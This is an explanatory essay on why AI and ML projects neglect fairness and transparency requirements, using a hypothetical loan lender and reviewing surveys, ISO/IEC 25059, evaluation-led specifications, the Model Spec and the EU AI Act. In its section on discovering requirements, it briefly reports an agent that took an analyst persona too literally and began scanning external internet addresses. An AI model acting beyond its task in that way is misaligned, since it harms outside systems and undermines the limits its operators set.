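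One possible reason is the effort involved. The credit card example starts with two requirements and ends with a graph of more than twenty nodes, and its creators do not claim that large graphs are easy to handle. Another possible reason is a lack of expertise. Portugal and colleagues write that knowledge about transparency is rare. When two of them reviewed suggested additions to the catalogue, they disagreed about whether relevance makes information more informative.

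Language models might reduce the work. In the same study, four experts asked ChatGPT to produce a transparency graph. In 2025, using GPT-4o, one of them got a graph with all but one of the catalogue's softgoals and no extras. Another, who gave the model no examples, got a graph that missed 28 softgoals. In the first case, the model may mostly have repeated what the expert had given it. Much stronger models are now available, but someone at the lender would still have to decide which suggestions mattered to its applicants.

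Skipping requirements work also creates rework. *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (2020) cites an estimate that fixing problems caused by poorly understood requirements takes 40–50% of the effort on software projects. The researchers call a lack of shared understanding "accidental" if the team could have avoided it. The case for established methods is strongest when neglect is accidental in this sense, as when the lender's developers and compliance officer never discuss sex discrimination because nobody arranged a meeting.

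None of these studies compared AI projects that used established methods with similar projects that did not, so they cannot show how much of the neglect is avoidable. Some of it could remain even if teams followed those methods carefully. Robiolo and colleagues list the eight product qualities in the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, and neither transparency nor fairness is among them. The lender's team could have written a testable requirement for every quality on that list without asking whether the software treated men and women equally.

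## The view that learned systems need different quality requirements

The second explanation for neglect starts from the gap in ISO/IEC 25010. On this view, engineers inherited lists, definitions and measures that suit software with hand-written rules but not software that learns its rules from data. Teams would then need new requirements, not just more diligence with the old ones.

### Qualities that may gain or lose importance

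Vogelsang and Borg came to this view through their interviews with four data scientists. They described freedom from discrimination as a new quality requirement and defined it as "using only logics of discrimination that are societally and legally accepted". This definition allows for context. One of the data scientists pointed out that sex and ethnicity may be essential information in a medical system. Vogelsang and Borg also warned that training can amplify a bias in the data as well as hide it. For example, a word that appears in 60% of the training sentences may appear in 70% of the model's predictions.

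Explainability matters more for learned systems because a trained model's outputs come without explanations unless someone requires them. The data scientist who worked on creditworthiness said that customers usually preferred models that showed how inputs related to outputs, even though this made the predictions less accurate. Transparency also matters more, because outsiders now need to know about the data as well as the code to understand how the system behaves.

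Retrainability, the ability to train a model again on new data, has no obvious equivalent in conventional software. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2023), in *Non-functional requirements for machine learning*, quote a practitioner who called it a new requirement because a team has to specify when to retrain, how, and with which data. The lender would need retrainability for when borrowers' behaviour changed, and also for privacy. One of Vogelsang and Borg's data scientists explained that if a borrower withdraws consent to the use of personal data, it is hard to remove that person from a model without retraining it.

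Other qualities may become less important. The doctoral thesis *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (Habibullah, 2025) names modularity (how easily developers can change one part of the software without affecting the rest) and compatibility (how well the software works alongside other systems). The likely reasoning is that developers replace a trained model's numerical weights as a whole instead of editing them piece by piece, and that teams often build a model for one particular environment.

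This is less convincing for the system around the model, because the lender's developers still have to maintain the application form, the connection to repayment records and the program that writes the letters. Habibullah's thesis itself later treats modularity as one of the most critical parts of maintainability.

### What practitioners rated as important

Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff interviewed ten practitioners between December 2020 and February 2021. They then ran a survey until April 2022, asking respondents to rate the importance of qualities that had come up in the interviews. They analysed up to 30 responses per question. About half of the respondents worked in Sweden, and 14 of the 30 were researchers.

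Respondents rated accuracy, reliability, integrity and security highest. Integrity here means that data is genuine and protected from unauthorised changes. Most respondents gave fairness a medium or medium-high rating, and few called it very important. Three said explainability was not important at all, and four said the same of privacy. In the interviews, eight of the ten practitioners mentioned accuracy or correctness, four explainability, three bias, two fairness and one retrainability.

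These rankings only weakly support the view, because reliability, integrity and security have long been concerns in conventional software. Respondents from universities considered fairness and transparency more important than respondents from industry did. The belief that fairness has become central may therefore be stronger among researchers than among people who build commercial systems, but only ten respondents came from industry, so the difference could be due to chance.

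The ratings also cannot show which qualities have gained or lost importance, because respondents rated the qualities only for learned systems and not for conventional software. The list did not include modularity or compatibility. The interviewers did ask which qualities mattered less than in traditional software, but practitioners disagreed. Some named portability, usability and efficiency, which others considered important.

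Respondents agreed more widely that people define and measure non-functional requirements differently for learned systems. Of the 28 surveyed, 64% said so and 18% disagreed. One interviewee gave two examples. A team can often adapt a model by giving it new data, without changing any code, so adaptability depends on the data. And a team that gets a better model can throw the old one away, but it still has to maintain the pipeline, the programs that prepare the data and train the model.

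In a survey by Habibullah and colleagues, seven of 29 respondents said they never had difficulty defining quality requirements for learned systems, and another 12 had difficulty in fewer than half of their projects. These answers are evidence against the view that existing methods generally fail for learned systems, because practitioners should then have constant trouble. As with the earlier surveys, though, some respondents may have had no difficulty because they had never tried to define such requirements.

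### New, altered and unchanged requirements

In *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, De Martino and Palomba reviewed 130 papers on learned systems, excluding large language models and generative AI. They sorted non-functional requirements into six classes: accuracy, efficiency, maintainability, resiliency, sustainability and usability. They placed fairness under sustainability and transparency under usability.

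The total number of requirements is uncertain. Habibullah's thesis gives the review's total as 30, while the review's February 2025 manuscript gives 31. Neither number matches the manuscript's tables. One table lists 33 requirements, while the other defines 29 of them and uses the remaining four only as class names.

De Martino and Palomba judged whether each of the 29 requirements was new, had a different meaning for learned systems, or was unchanged.

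| Judgement | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| New | 10 | Accuracy, fairness, ethics, accountability, interpretability, retrainability |
| Altered meaning | 16 | Transparency, explainability, privacy, security, reliability |
| Same meaning | 3 | Performance, traceability, imperceptibility |

By this count, 26 of the 29 differ in some way from their conventional versions, which seems to support the view strongly. However, the labels are the two researchers' own judgements, and some are debatable. They label interpretability as new and explainability as altered, yet they define both largely as whether people can understand a model's predictions. They also label accountability as new, although people held organisations responsible for their software long before it learned from data.

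Accuracy, which they also label as new, brings back the old dispute about what counts as non-functional. One of Vogelsang and Borg's data scientists considered predictive power a functional requirement because the customer pays for good predictions.

The review is better evidence of what researchers study. Of its 130 papers, 104 dealt with accuracy, 34 with fairness, 15 with explainability, eight with transparency and one with ethics. Only two of the papers came from the main requirements engineering conference. Researchers have done a fair amount of work on fairness, but mostly published it where requirements engineers are less likely to read it. That could help explain why lists of requirements lag behind the research, even if nothing about learned systems makes fairness unusually hard to specify.

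### Which part of the system a requirement covers

This research's most useful idea is scope, the part of a system to which a requirement applies. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, distinguish five possible scopes: the training data, the algorithm that learns from it, the resulting model, the model's results and the whole system. They considered 19 qualities and decided in a series of meetings where each could apply. Fairness, for example, applies to all five, while repeatability applies only to the results and the whole system.

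In the loan system, the five scopes lead to different requirements:

| Scope | Possible fairness requirement |
|---|---|
| Training data | The records shall include at least 20,000 past loans to women. |
| Algorithm | Training shall give errors about women the same total weight as errors about men. |
| Model | Of the applicants with an estimated 5% risk of default, about 5% of the women and 5% of the men shall default. |
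| Results | The software's approval rates for women and men with similar finances shall differ by no more than two percentage points. |
| Whole system | The same limit shall apply after loan officers have reviewed the refusals. |

Meeting one of these requirements does not guarantee meeting the next. The lender could collect records of 20,000 loans to women and still have no information about creditworthy women whom its officers wrongly refused, because a refused loan has no repayment record. An algorithm that gives both groups equal weight cannot supply those missing cases.

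A gap in approval rates can also appear after training. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar finances apply, and the model puts 800 of each below the 8% cut-off for risk, so the software approves 80% of both groups. In a recession, the lender lowers the cut-off to 6%. If only 700 of the men and 500 of the women are below that, the approval rates fall to 70% for men and 50% for women, although nobody has changed the data or the model.

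Loan officers could create a gap even if the cut-off stayed at 8%. If they overruled 60 of the 200 refusals for men but only 20 of the 200 for women, the final approval rates would be 86% and 82%. A test of the model alone would miss this. (Whether equal approval rates are the right goal depends on which definition of fairness the lender adopts.)

A requirement for the whole system reveals the most problems, but it does not specify whether data scientists or loan officers have to make a change, so the lender would probably need requirements at several levels.

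Practitioners do not seem to divide their requirements this way. In the 2023 survey, 21 of 29 respondents said they defined non-functional requirements for the whole system, five for the model and three for the data. Respondents apparently chose one answer each, since the answers total 29, and at least one commented that every part needs its own requirements. In the interviews, by contrast, eight of ten said they defined them for the model and only two for the data.

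The parts of a learned system that a quality applies to depend on how the quality is defined, and the definitions remain unsettled. Habibullah and colleagues (2022) defined transparency as how far a user can infer why the system made a decision, and decided that it could apply to everything except training data. A regulator would also want to know where a lender's records came from, and if transparency covers that, it applies to training data too. The researchers acknowledge that their choices may be subjective. When the three of them separately screened 50 papers to see which treated ethics as a quality of learned systems, they agreed no more often than chance would predict.

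### A five-step framework

Habibullah's thesis makes scope part of a framework for managing non-functional requirements. The first four steps deal with types of quality, such as fairness, and the last with individual requirements. Teams can go back and forth between steps. For the loan system, it might work like this:

1. **Select and rank the qualities.** The lender chooses fairness, explainability, accuracy and security from a longer list and puts them in order of priority.
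2. **Define each quality and its scope.** The team writes down what fairness means for loans and decides that it needs requirements for the training data, the results and the whole system.
3. **Balance trade-offs.** A simpler model would be easier to explain but might wrongly refuse more people. The team decides how much accuracy it would give up.
4. **Choose measures.** For fairness in the whole system, the team compares final approval rates every month.
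5. **Write individual requirements.** Using a template, the team records each requirement precisely, including the limit of two percentage points.

Much of this resembles the NFR Framework, which already had catalogues of qualities and a way to record trade-offs. The main addition is the explicit choice of scope. Habibullah acknowledges that parts of the framework would probably help with any software.

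To evaluate the framework, Habibullah interviewed five practitioners in four sessions of 50 to 60 minutes in September and October 2023. They had six to 25 years of experience, and three worked in the car industry. Habibullah describes the interviews as a way to get preliminary feedback and plans a case study of the framework in practice. Five people's opinions cannot show whether teams using the framework would write more or better fairness requirements. Habibullah also still plans to develop rigorous catalogues of definitions and measures, so a lender that reached the fourth step would have to find many of its measures elsewhere.

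### A quality standard for AI systems

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, have tried to fill the gap with ISO/IEC 25059, which extends the list of qualities in ISO/IEC 25010 to AI systems. The first edition appeared in June 2023 (ISO, 2023).

In the draft that ISO (2022) circulated for comment, the additions to the model of product quality include:

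- **User controllability:** whether a user can intervene appropriately and in time.
- **Functional adaptability:** whether the system can learn from data or earlier actions and use what it learns in later predictions.
- **Robustness:** whether the system can keep up its level of performance in any circumstances.
- **Transparency:** whether relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system.
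- **Intervenability:** whether an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm.

The draft also includes a warning that AI systems, especially those that use machine learning, do not usually give correct results in every situation, so teams need to measure errors carefully. A separate model covers quality in use, meaning how well the product serves people in practice. The draft adds transparency to this model as well, along with "societal and ethical risk mitigation", the degree to which a system reduces potential risks to society.

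Fairness has no entry of its own and appears only in a note on societal and ethical risk mitigation, in a list that also includes accountability, privacy, respect for the rule of law and labour practices. One purpose of the standard is to let teams check whether their requirements are complete. A lender that checked only the draft's headings would be reminded of transparency but not of fairness.

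ISO is already revising the standard, and by June 2026 it had closed voting on a draft of the second edition. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a web page for software architects, refers to a final draft, normally the last stage before publication. The page lists six additions to the product quality model, including environmental sustainability but not fairness. The European standards body CEN held a public enquiry on its version, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), from 26 December 2025 to 22 February 2026, and plans to publish it in July 2027. ISO is also revising ISO/IEC 25058, the companion guide to measuring these qualities.

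### Why training data is not a specification

A longer list of qualities helps only if a team writes a specification. Habibullah's thesis summarises research by Kuwajima and colleagues, who compared machine learning models with the family of standards that includes ISO/IEC 25010. They concluded that the lack of a requirements specification and the lack of robustness affected the quality models most.

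Training data cannot take the place of a specification. A lender's records of past loans, for example, show only which borrowers repaid, not how many creditworthy applicants the software may refuse or whether it may count part-time work against someone. Two models could fit the records equally well and differ on both points. The records also offer little guidance on applicants unlike any past borrower.

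Testing the model on records held back from training does not solve this, because those records come from the same history. If the lender rarely lent to self-employed women, the training and test records will both contain few of them, and a high test score will be weak evidence of how the model treats them.

Vogelsang and Borg quote Breck and colleagues, who liken training to compilation, the step that turns source code into a program a computer can run. In this comparison, the training data is part of the source code. A team has to check source code against a specification, so the data cannot also be the specification. Vogelsang and Borg suggest treating requirements on data as a separate class.

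Writing requirements first can be hard, though. One data scientist described needing about 20 of 100 attributes of a person without knowing in advance which 20. The data scientist had to ask for consent to use all 100, and the legal department then objected that the project was collecting 80 it did not use. A programmer who writes rules by hand would usually know in advance which attributes they need.

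### Old qualities with new measures

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that learned systems need different quality requirements. The qualities may be old, and only the ways of measuring them new. One respondent to the 2023 survey said that non-functional requirements were essential for real-time systems, whether or not they used machine learning. Leite and Cappelli's work on transparency predates the current AI boom, and ISO/IEC 25059 keeps the structure of the older standard. De Martino and Palomba label 16 requirements as altered, by which they mean old qualities with new meanings.

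Even retrainability may be less new than it sounds. Habibullah and colleagues searched a large database of research up to September 2021 and found no papers that used the word together with machine learning. They suspected that researchers were discussing the same idea under other names.

Habibullah adapted two common measures of modularity, coupling and cohesion, to learned systems, but the results differed little from those of the traditional measures. Coupling reflects how many other parts each part of the software depends on, and cohesion reflects how closely the functions within a part belong together. The new versions also count links through data files and models, and the cohesion measure counts shared functions from machine learning libraries. Across ten popular open-source projects, average coupling was only 0.14% higher than with the traditional measure, and average cohesion was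 3.4% higher. The new measures could miss some links, and they did not assess the data or the models themselves.

The sceptic's case is weaker for fairness. Even if fairness is an old quality, ISO/IEC 25010 leaves it out, and new measures for the listed qualities would not add it. Considering scope also does more than supply a new measure, because a team may find that it needs several requirements where it had planned one.

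But a better list of quality requirements may not end the neglect. The practitioners whom Robiolo and colleagues surveyed often left maintainability and reliability undocumented, even though both are in ISO/IEC 25010. Fairness could also go undocumented if it were added to the list.

An experiment could separate the two readings. Analysts would write requirements for two versions of the loan software, one with hand-written rules and one with a trained model. For each version, half the analysts would use ISO/IEC 25010 with a guide to measuring its qualities in learned systems, and half would use a list written for AI. Independent reviewers would then count the important requirements each group missed. If learned systems need different requirements, the AI list should help mainly with the trained model, because analysts without it would overlook matters such as when to retrain. If only the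 measures are new, both groups should identify much the same qualities. If the AI list led to as many extra fairness requirements for the hand-written rules as for the trained model, ISO/IEC 25010 was incomplete for all software.

An easier test would be to repeat the 2023 survey and ask each respondent to rate every quality twice, once for a conventional system and once for a learned system with the same purpose. Neither Vogelsang and Borg nor Habibullah and colleagues made this comparison.

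## The view that requirements must be discovered from the system's behaviour

Better habits and longer lists of qualities help only if a team can write its requirements before it builds the system. On a third view, teams that work with language models often can't, especially when the model acts as an agent, because nobody can predict everything an agent will do with its tools. They have to discover the requirements from its behaviour instead. The data scientist who could not choose a model's attributes in advance faced a milder form of this problem. If this view is right, it is normal for a project to start without a fairness requirement, and what matters is whether the team discovers one later.

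### Interviews with people who build agents

The main evidence comes from Cannavale and colleagues, who interviewed 36 people for 60 to 90 minutes each. They recruited participants through their own contacts, referrals and a LinkedIn post. Twenty-two participants worked in Europe, eight in Canada and six in the United States. Most were developers, and 15 worked in teams of three or fewer.

They used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into categories, and recruited more people where a category still seemed underdeveloped. The last 11 interviews added nothing new to the categories. Six participants then gave feedback on the finished theory and confirmed it.

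This method suits the question of how teams work, but it can't show how many teams work that way. The researchers relied entirely on what participants told them and did not examine any prompts or test sets. One participant described an exception to the general pattern, a small, well-defined project where the simple specification the team wrote at the start turned out to be "pretty spot on". So at least some teams can specify an agent in advance.

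### From a vague need to a new requirement

Cannavale and colleagues describe a loop of four phases, in which a conflict in each phase pushes the team into the next. Suppose the lender wants an agent to answer applicants' questions so that loan officers get fewer calls.

In the scoping phase, the team decides which parts of the job need an agent. Ordinary software can calculate a repayment, but an agent may be better at explaining a refusal to someone confused by the letter. At this point, teams often show the client a rough working version instead of a written specification. The client's needs have to go into a prompt, and participants disagreed about whether writing one was a requirements decision or an implementation detail.

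The team then builds the agent by choosing a model and tools and writing the prompt. One participant estimated that prompting was 80% of the work. Control conflicts with non-determinism at this stage, because strict rules make an agent predictable but remove the flexibility that was the reason for using one. Teams accept some unpredictability and set tighter limits where mistakes would do more damage. The lender might let the agent phrase its answers freely but never let it alter an application.

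Teams then evaluate the agent with test sets, unusual cases and repeated runs, because one good answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. The technical team builds the agent but the client accepts it, which creates a conflict between them. The client usually makes the final decision.

In the last phase, the team discovers unwritten requirements. One participant described a log-analysis agent whose prompt gave it the persona of an analyst. The agent took this "too literally" and began writing scripts to scan external internet addresses, so the participant proposed a drastic rewrite of the prompt. Presumably no one had thought to forbid such scans. A requirement based on this failure might read, "The agent shall read the logs it receives and shall not contact any outside address." The team could test it by supplying logs full of suspicious addresses and checking that the agent contacted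 none of them.

In this phase, a fixed specification conflicts with requirements that come from failures. Teams resolve the conflict by rewriting requirements as evaluation criteria for the next round. Cannavale and colleagues acknowledge that working in rounds is not new, but they claim that the rounds change a requirement from a statement of what the system must do into a test of how it behaves.

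That claim is easier to defend than the idea that no requirements can be set before the system is built. Even when a system is too unpredictable for its exact outputs to be specified, its developers can still set limits on them. The lender can't write down every answer its agent should give, but it can decide before building anything that the agent must never promise a loan.

### System prompts as requirements

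A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The lender's might include "Explain the main reasons for a refusal in plain language" and "Never predict whether an application will succeed". An analyst could read both as requirements, but the model also receives them as input. Changing a sentence can therefore change what the agent does, as changing a line of code would. In follow-up comments, participants told Cannavale and colleagues that the prompt often replaces a separate specification.

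This saves work, but it leaves the team with nothing independent to check the prompt against. A developer who shortened the prompt to cut costs could delete the only record of a requirement along with its implementation. The model also might not follow an instruction in the prompt. Cannavale and colleagues recommend that teams keep old versions of their prompts, review them with stakeholders and trace requirements decisions into them.

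Breaux and Singhal describe similar findings from research on prompt programming, which treats prompts as programs written in ordinary language. Programmers often see an unwanted output and realise they had left tacit knowledge out of the prompt. The lender's team might learn this way what its loan officers already know about seasonal workers.

Breaux and Singhal also describe a trend in the opposite direction, called spec-driven development, in which developers write a specification for a coding agent before it produces any code. In the mildest version, the specification guides only the first draft. In a stricter version, the team keeps the specification up to date and tests whether the code meets it. In the strictest, developers edit only the specification, and the agent generates the code from it.

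The two trends are compatible because the team can inspect the program a coding agent produces before anyone uses it, whereas the lender's agent decides what to do while an applicant is talking to it.

### Tests in place of a specification

In evaluation-led development, a team uses test sets, scoring rules and thresholds as its specification. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives this a formal definition. Let $c$ be one version of the system, including its code, data, model and prompt, and let $B(c)$ be its behaviour. The specification $S$ consists of a test set $D$, measures $m_1, \dots, m_J$ and a threshold $\tau_j$ for each measure. The acceptable versions are

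$$\mathcal{A}(S) = \{\,c : m_j(B(c), D) \le \tau_j \text{ for every } j\,\}$$

For measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, the inequality runs the other way. Any version that meets every threshold is acceptable, however it words its answers. For the lender's agent, the specification might look like this:

| Measure | Test set | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasons for a refusal | 500 questions from refused applicants | At least 95% correct |
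| Promises of a loan | 200 conversations in which applicants press for a prediction | At most 1% |
| Fairness gap | The same 500 questions in fluent and in faulty English | At most 2 percentage points' difference in correct answers |
| Speed | All of the above | 95% of answers within 5 seconds |

Alenezi lists "fairness gap" as one possible measure, alongside accuracy, speed, cost and others. So this kind of specification covers fairness only if someone adds that measure. If nobody does, an agent that gives worse answers to people with faulty English can meet every other threshold.

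Whether an agent passes also depends partly on chance, because the team sees only a sample of its behaviour. Alenezi calls a test statistically sound at level $\delta$ if the probability of accepting an unacceptable system is at most $\delta$. Suppose the lender tolerates a particular mistake in at most 5% of conversations and accepts any agent that makes none in the test. An agent with a true error rate just above 5% would pass a test of 20 conversations about 36% of the time. The lender needs 59 conversations to bring that chance below 5%.

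Many answers have no single correct wording, so teams write a rubric describing what a good answer must contain, and a person or another model grades answers against it. Breaux and Singhal cite research in which model graders gave biased scores and in some settings did little better than chance. They also cite evidence that people rate fluent text more highly whether or not it is accurate. Either kind of grader could therefore accept a fluent but false explanation of a refusal.

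Alenezi's paper mainly synthesises other research, and Alenezi acknowledges that nobody has adequately measured the size of these new practices' effects. The paper shows how a team could specify fairness through tests, but it does not show that teams do this.

### Published behaviour specifications

Some developers of language models publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, which works much like a requirements document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour the company wants, not how training produces it. It is meant mainly for people to read, rather than models.

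OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour it expects up to three months ahead. The company therefore sets a target before its models reach it, which counts against the strongest form of the discovery view. But OpenAI also revises the document when testing or public feedback reveals a problem, much as participants in Cannavale and colleagues' study revised their prompts.

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec appeared in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values because models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address. The values are faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines honesty and transparency as a model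 being truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about.

This is narrower than what the lender's regulator would mean by transparency. An agent could be completely truthful about what it knows and still have no access to the reasons the loan model refused someone. Fairness is not one of the five values, although OpenAI referred to a fairness principle in the Model Spec in 2025.

The document also ranks its rules. Users and developers can't override the hard rules, which mostly concern serious harm and breaking the law. In OpenAI's account from March 2026, truthfulness is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with the previous one and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. He also criticised many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at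 once, so they give little guidance on hard cases. Test sets can have the same fault, since a team learns little about fairness from a case that any sensible agent would handle well.

Guo and Wolfe released 596 test prompts, covering 225 clauses, to measure how well models follow the document (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026). Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric. A model responds, and a second model scores the response five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The response complies if its median score is 6 or 7. By this measure, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

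Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they are not weighted by how important each clause is or how often it matters in practice. The suite has fewer than three prompts per clause on average, all of them simple, everyday text conversations, and it does not yet cover agents. It also predates the October version, so the percentages measure how well models met an earlier set of requirements.

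Outside the company, Chan found in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that some published behaviours have no clearly matching test. For example, OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.3 Codex model discusses how the model avoids destroying data, but does not clearly evaluate whether it stops to ask for approval when it should. Chan recommends that developers report test results for every behaviour in their specifications, or explain why they did not test it. He warns that developers under pressure to show good results might respond by making their requirements vaguer or leaving out the difficult ones.

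Chan raises the possibility that companies building on someone else's model should publish specifications too. A lender, for example, has the expertise and a reason to write rules for explaining loan refusals, while the model's developer is unlikely to write them.

### Whether the loop finds fairness

The study by Cannavale and colleagues provides a test of the discovery view, because its participants had already built agents and watched them fail. If fairness and transparency requirements emerge from behaviour, some should have emerged by then. They found that non-determinism made several quality requirements more prominent, including guardrails and fallback mechanisms, factual correctness, speed and the cost of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for). Their findings do not include fairness or ethics, and they mention explainability only when discussing earlier research.

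The findings come closest to transparency in remarks about agents as black boxes. Participants responded by adding constraints and checks, which help the team control the agent but don't give an applicant reasons. But one participant's team added a requirement against unfounded confidence after reviewing its failures, and the product manager delayed the release. That requirement concerns honesty, so the loop can produce at least one with an ethical side.

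The absence of fairness from the findings is weak evidence by itself, because the interviews covered how teams work rather than particular qualities, and an agent that reads server logs has little opportunity to discriminate. The researchers also expect their theory to fit less well in heavily regulated fields, which would include consumer lending. Some participants reported that legal constraints such as the EU's AI Act can block or change a requirement before anyone evaluates the agent.

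Still, the loop may miss unfairness more often than other faults, because unfair treatment is sometimes visible only in a comparison. A developer can see in a single run that an agent is scanning outside computers. But suppose the lender's agent tells one refused applicant the reasons and how to correct a wrong entry, and tells another only the reasons. Both answers are accurate, and a reviewer who read only one would probably pass it. The problem appears only when someone compares hundreds of conversations and finds that people who write faulty English are seldom told how to correct errors. The applicants can't report this either, because they don't see each other's answers.

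### Finding only what the team looks for

The general objection is that a team discovers only the failures its tests can reveal. One of Cannavale and colleagues' participants said that test sets often come from a language model. Breaux and Singhal point out that needs people never write down are unlikely to be in a model's training data, so a generated test set may well omit the same needs the developers overlooked. The client's final say doesn't solve this, because the client at the lender is a manager who wants fewer phone calls, not an applicant.

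An overall threshold can hide the problem even when the test set includes the right cases. Suppose 60 of 600 test questions come from people writing in a second language, and the agent gives wrong reasons for 12 of those questions and for none of the others. Its reasons are right 98% of the time overall, above the 95% threshold, but only 80% of the time for second-language writers.

Defenders of the discovery view can reply that teams can design test sets around the people the system affects. The lender could set a separate threshold for each group and include enough cases from each to make the result reliable. It could also write pairs of questions that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or command of English, and run each pair many times, since a single difference could be due to chance. Refused applicants could help write the questions and the rubric.

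Asking the public about general principles is a weaker substitute. In 2025, OpenAI compared people's preferences among model responses with a model's rankings based on the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty and fairness. But people can approve of a fairness principle without knowing how an agent treats them compared with someone else.

The reply works, but it gives up part of the original view. To build such a test set, the team must first decide which groups to compare and which differences would be unjustified, and that is a fairness requirement, however rough, stated before observing any behaviour. The loop can still improve that requirement by showing that a threshold is too loose or that the agent disadvantages a group nobody had considered. To discover such a group, the lender would have to keep examining real conversations and complaints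 after release, and record enough about applicants to notice a pattern.

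## The view that organisations include these qualities only when obliged

Examining complaints and conversations after release takes staff time, which somebody with a budget has to approve. On a fourth view, teams neglect fairness and transparency mostly because nobody with authority over the project insists on them. Teams could write and test requirements for these qualities, but they work on what somebody does insist on instead.

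The lender's incentives show how this could happen. When a borrower defaults, the loss appears in the accounts and a manager has to explain it. But nobody records the interest the lender loses when the software refuses someone who would have repaid, and the applicant bears most of the harm. So a data scientist who spends three weeks reducing wrongful refusals has little to show a manager.

If incentives explain why teams neglect fairness, teams should take care over whatever clients pay for, and take up fairness when a client, a law or an auditor requires it. If the cause were general carelessness about requirements, they would neglect accuracy and deadlines too.

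### How fairness enters a project

The most detailed evidence comes from interviews with 26 people, which Boufaied and two co-authors published in December 2025. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average. The participants worked in telecommunications, health care, banking, computer vision and other fields, and had an average of four and a half years' experience.

Fairness usually came up when somebody noticed a problem with the data. A participant in Ecuador found that an American dataset did not match the local Black population and that the models kept making mistakes about people with dark skin, so the company had its own team create and label data instead. Some of these problems did not involve unjustified treatment. Another participant called it a fairness concern that the data contained too few customers with incomes above 10 million dollars to model them.

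One participant, a data science manager, described much of the formal practice in the study. His team used planning templates that put fairness on the agenda, recorded requirements in an issue tracker, broke results down by gender, age and region, and calculated several fairness measures. Yet he said that fairness would lose priority "unless fairness was explicitly framed as a product requirement". This is only one person's account, but it is the strongest support in the study for the fourth view, because his team already had the methods and still needed someone to insist on fairness.

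Six participants said their organisations did not document fairness requirements. One of them, who worked in banking and telecommunications, said everything went through internal meetings. Others kept requirements in issue trackers, shared drives or code repositories.

Participants also gave different answers about who interprets these requirements. Some named developers and domain experts, while one named a senior engineering manager, a director and a vice-president. Another named the client, which was a government, and the labelling and testing teams. Boufaied's stakeholder categories include clients but not the people the software is used to judge.

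### What fairness loses to

Boufaied writes that most participants left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines, but cites only ten of the 26 in support. One of them put deadlines first and called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake" compared with features. Another met the deadline and told the customer that some fairness problems remained. Some participants differed, including two who said they put fairness first and would extend a deadline for it.

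This pattern fits the incentive view fairly well. Clients notice a late delivery or a missing feature and can check an accuracy figure, but they are unlikely to notice unequal treatment unless they look for it.

Some of the neglect looks more like misunderstanding. One participant said that a model for Covid-19 data was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, although that figure can hide much worse results for a small group. Another knew how to compare false positives between groups but still listed a general accuracy measure as a main measure of fairness. Boufaied identifies seven participants who relied on ordinary performance measures to judge fairness. A manager's authority alone would not have helped, because some of these teams would probably have reported their accuracy if asked to prove fairness.

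The study has several limits. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and 12 of the 26 were academics, researchers or research-and-development specialists, who may face less pressure from clients than other developers. The researchers didn't compare the answers with project documents. The interviews may also have created some of the awareness that the researchers found. One participant said he was hearing of fairness for the first time, then gave a reasonable definition after discussion and guidance from the interviewer. None of the research questions concerned legal duties, so the study can't show whether practitioners with such duties behaved differently.

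The organisational explanation predates these interviews. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners about responsible AI work, focusing on major companies that develop or use AI. They identified which organisational structures helped or hindered that work and what would have to change for it to succeed. Boufaied cites their study among several that attribute inconsistent fairness practices partly to scarce resources and a lack of accountability.

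Boufaied also summarises a 2019 study by Holstein and colleagues, who interviewed practitioners and surveyed 267. They found that academics concentrated on algorithms and measures, while practitioners focused on collecting data and often had to audit systems with little demographic information. A team that has no record of applicants' ethnicity cannot compare ethnic groups, however good its methods are, and it often needs permission from managers and lawyers to collect that data.

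### Duties for high-risk systems

A legal duty could provide the missing pressure. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A lender that builds its own loan software is both. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and the European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example. The lender's trained model would therefore be high-risk, but the version with hand-written rules would probably fall outside the Act, which does not cover software that only follows rules people have defined.

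Four articles turn parts of fairness and transparency into duties for high-risk systems:

| Article | Duty | How the lender might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them | Compare the repayment records of men and women before training |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | Store the data, model version and result for each decision |
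| 13, information for deployers | Give deployers what they need to interpret the output and use it properly, including known limitations | Tell loan officers which applicants the model has seldom seen |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it and override it | Let a loan officer reverse a refusal, and show why the case is doubtful |

Article 13 requires transparency towards deployers, which at the lender means its own loan officers. A team could write excellent instructions for them and still send refused applicants a letter with no reasons. Other provisions in the Act and in EU privacy law give applicants some rights to an explanation.

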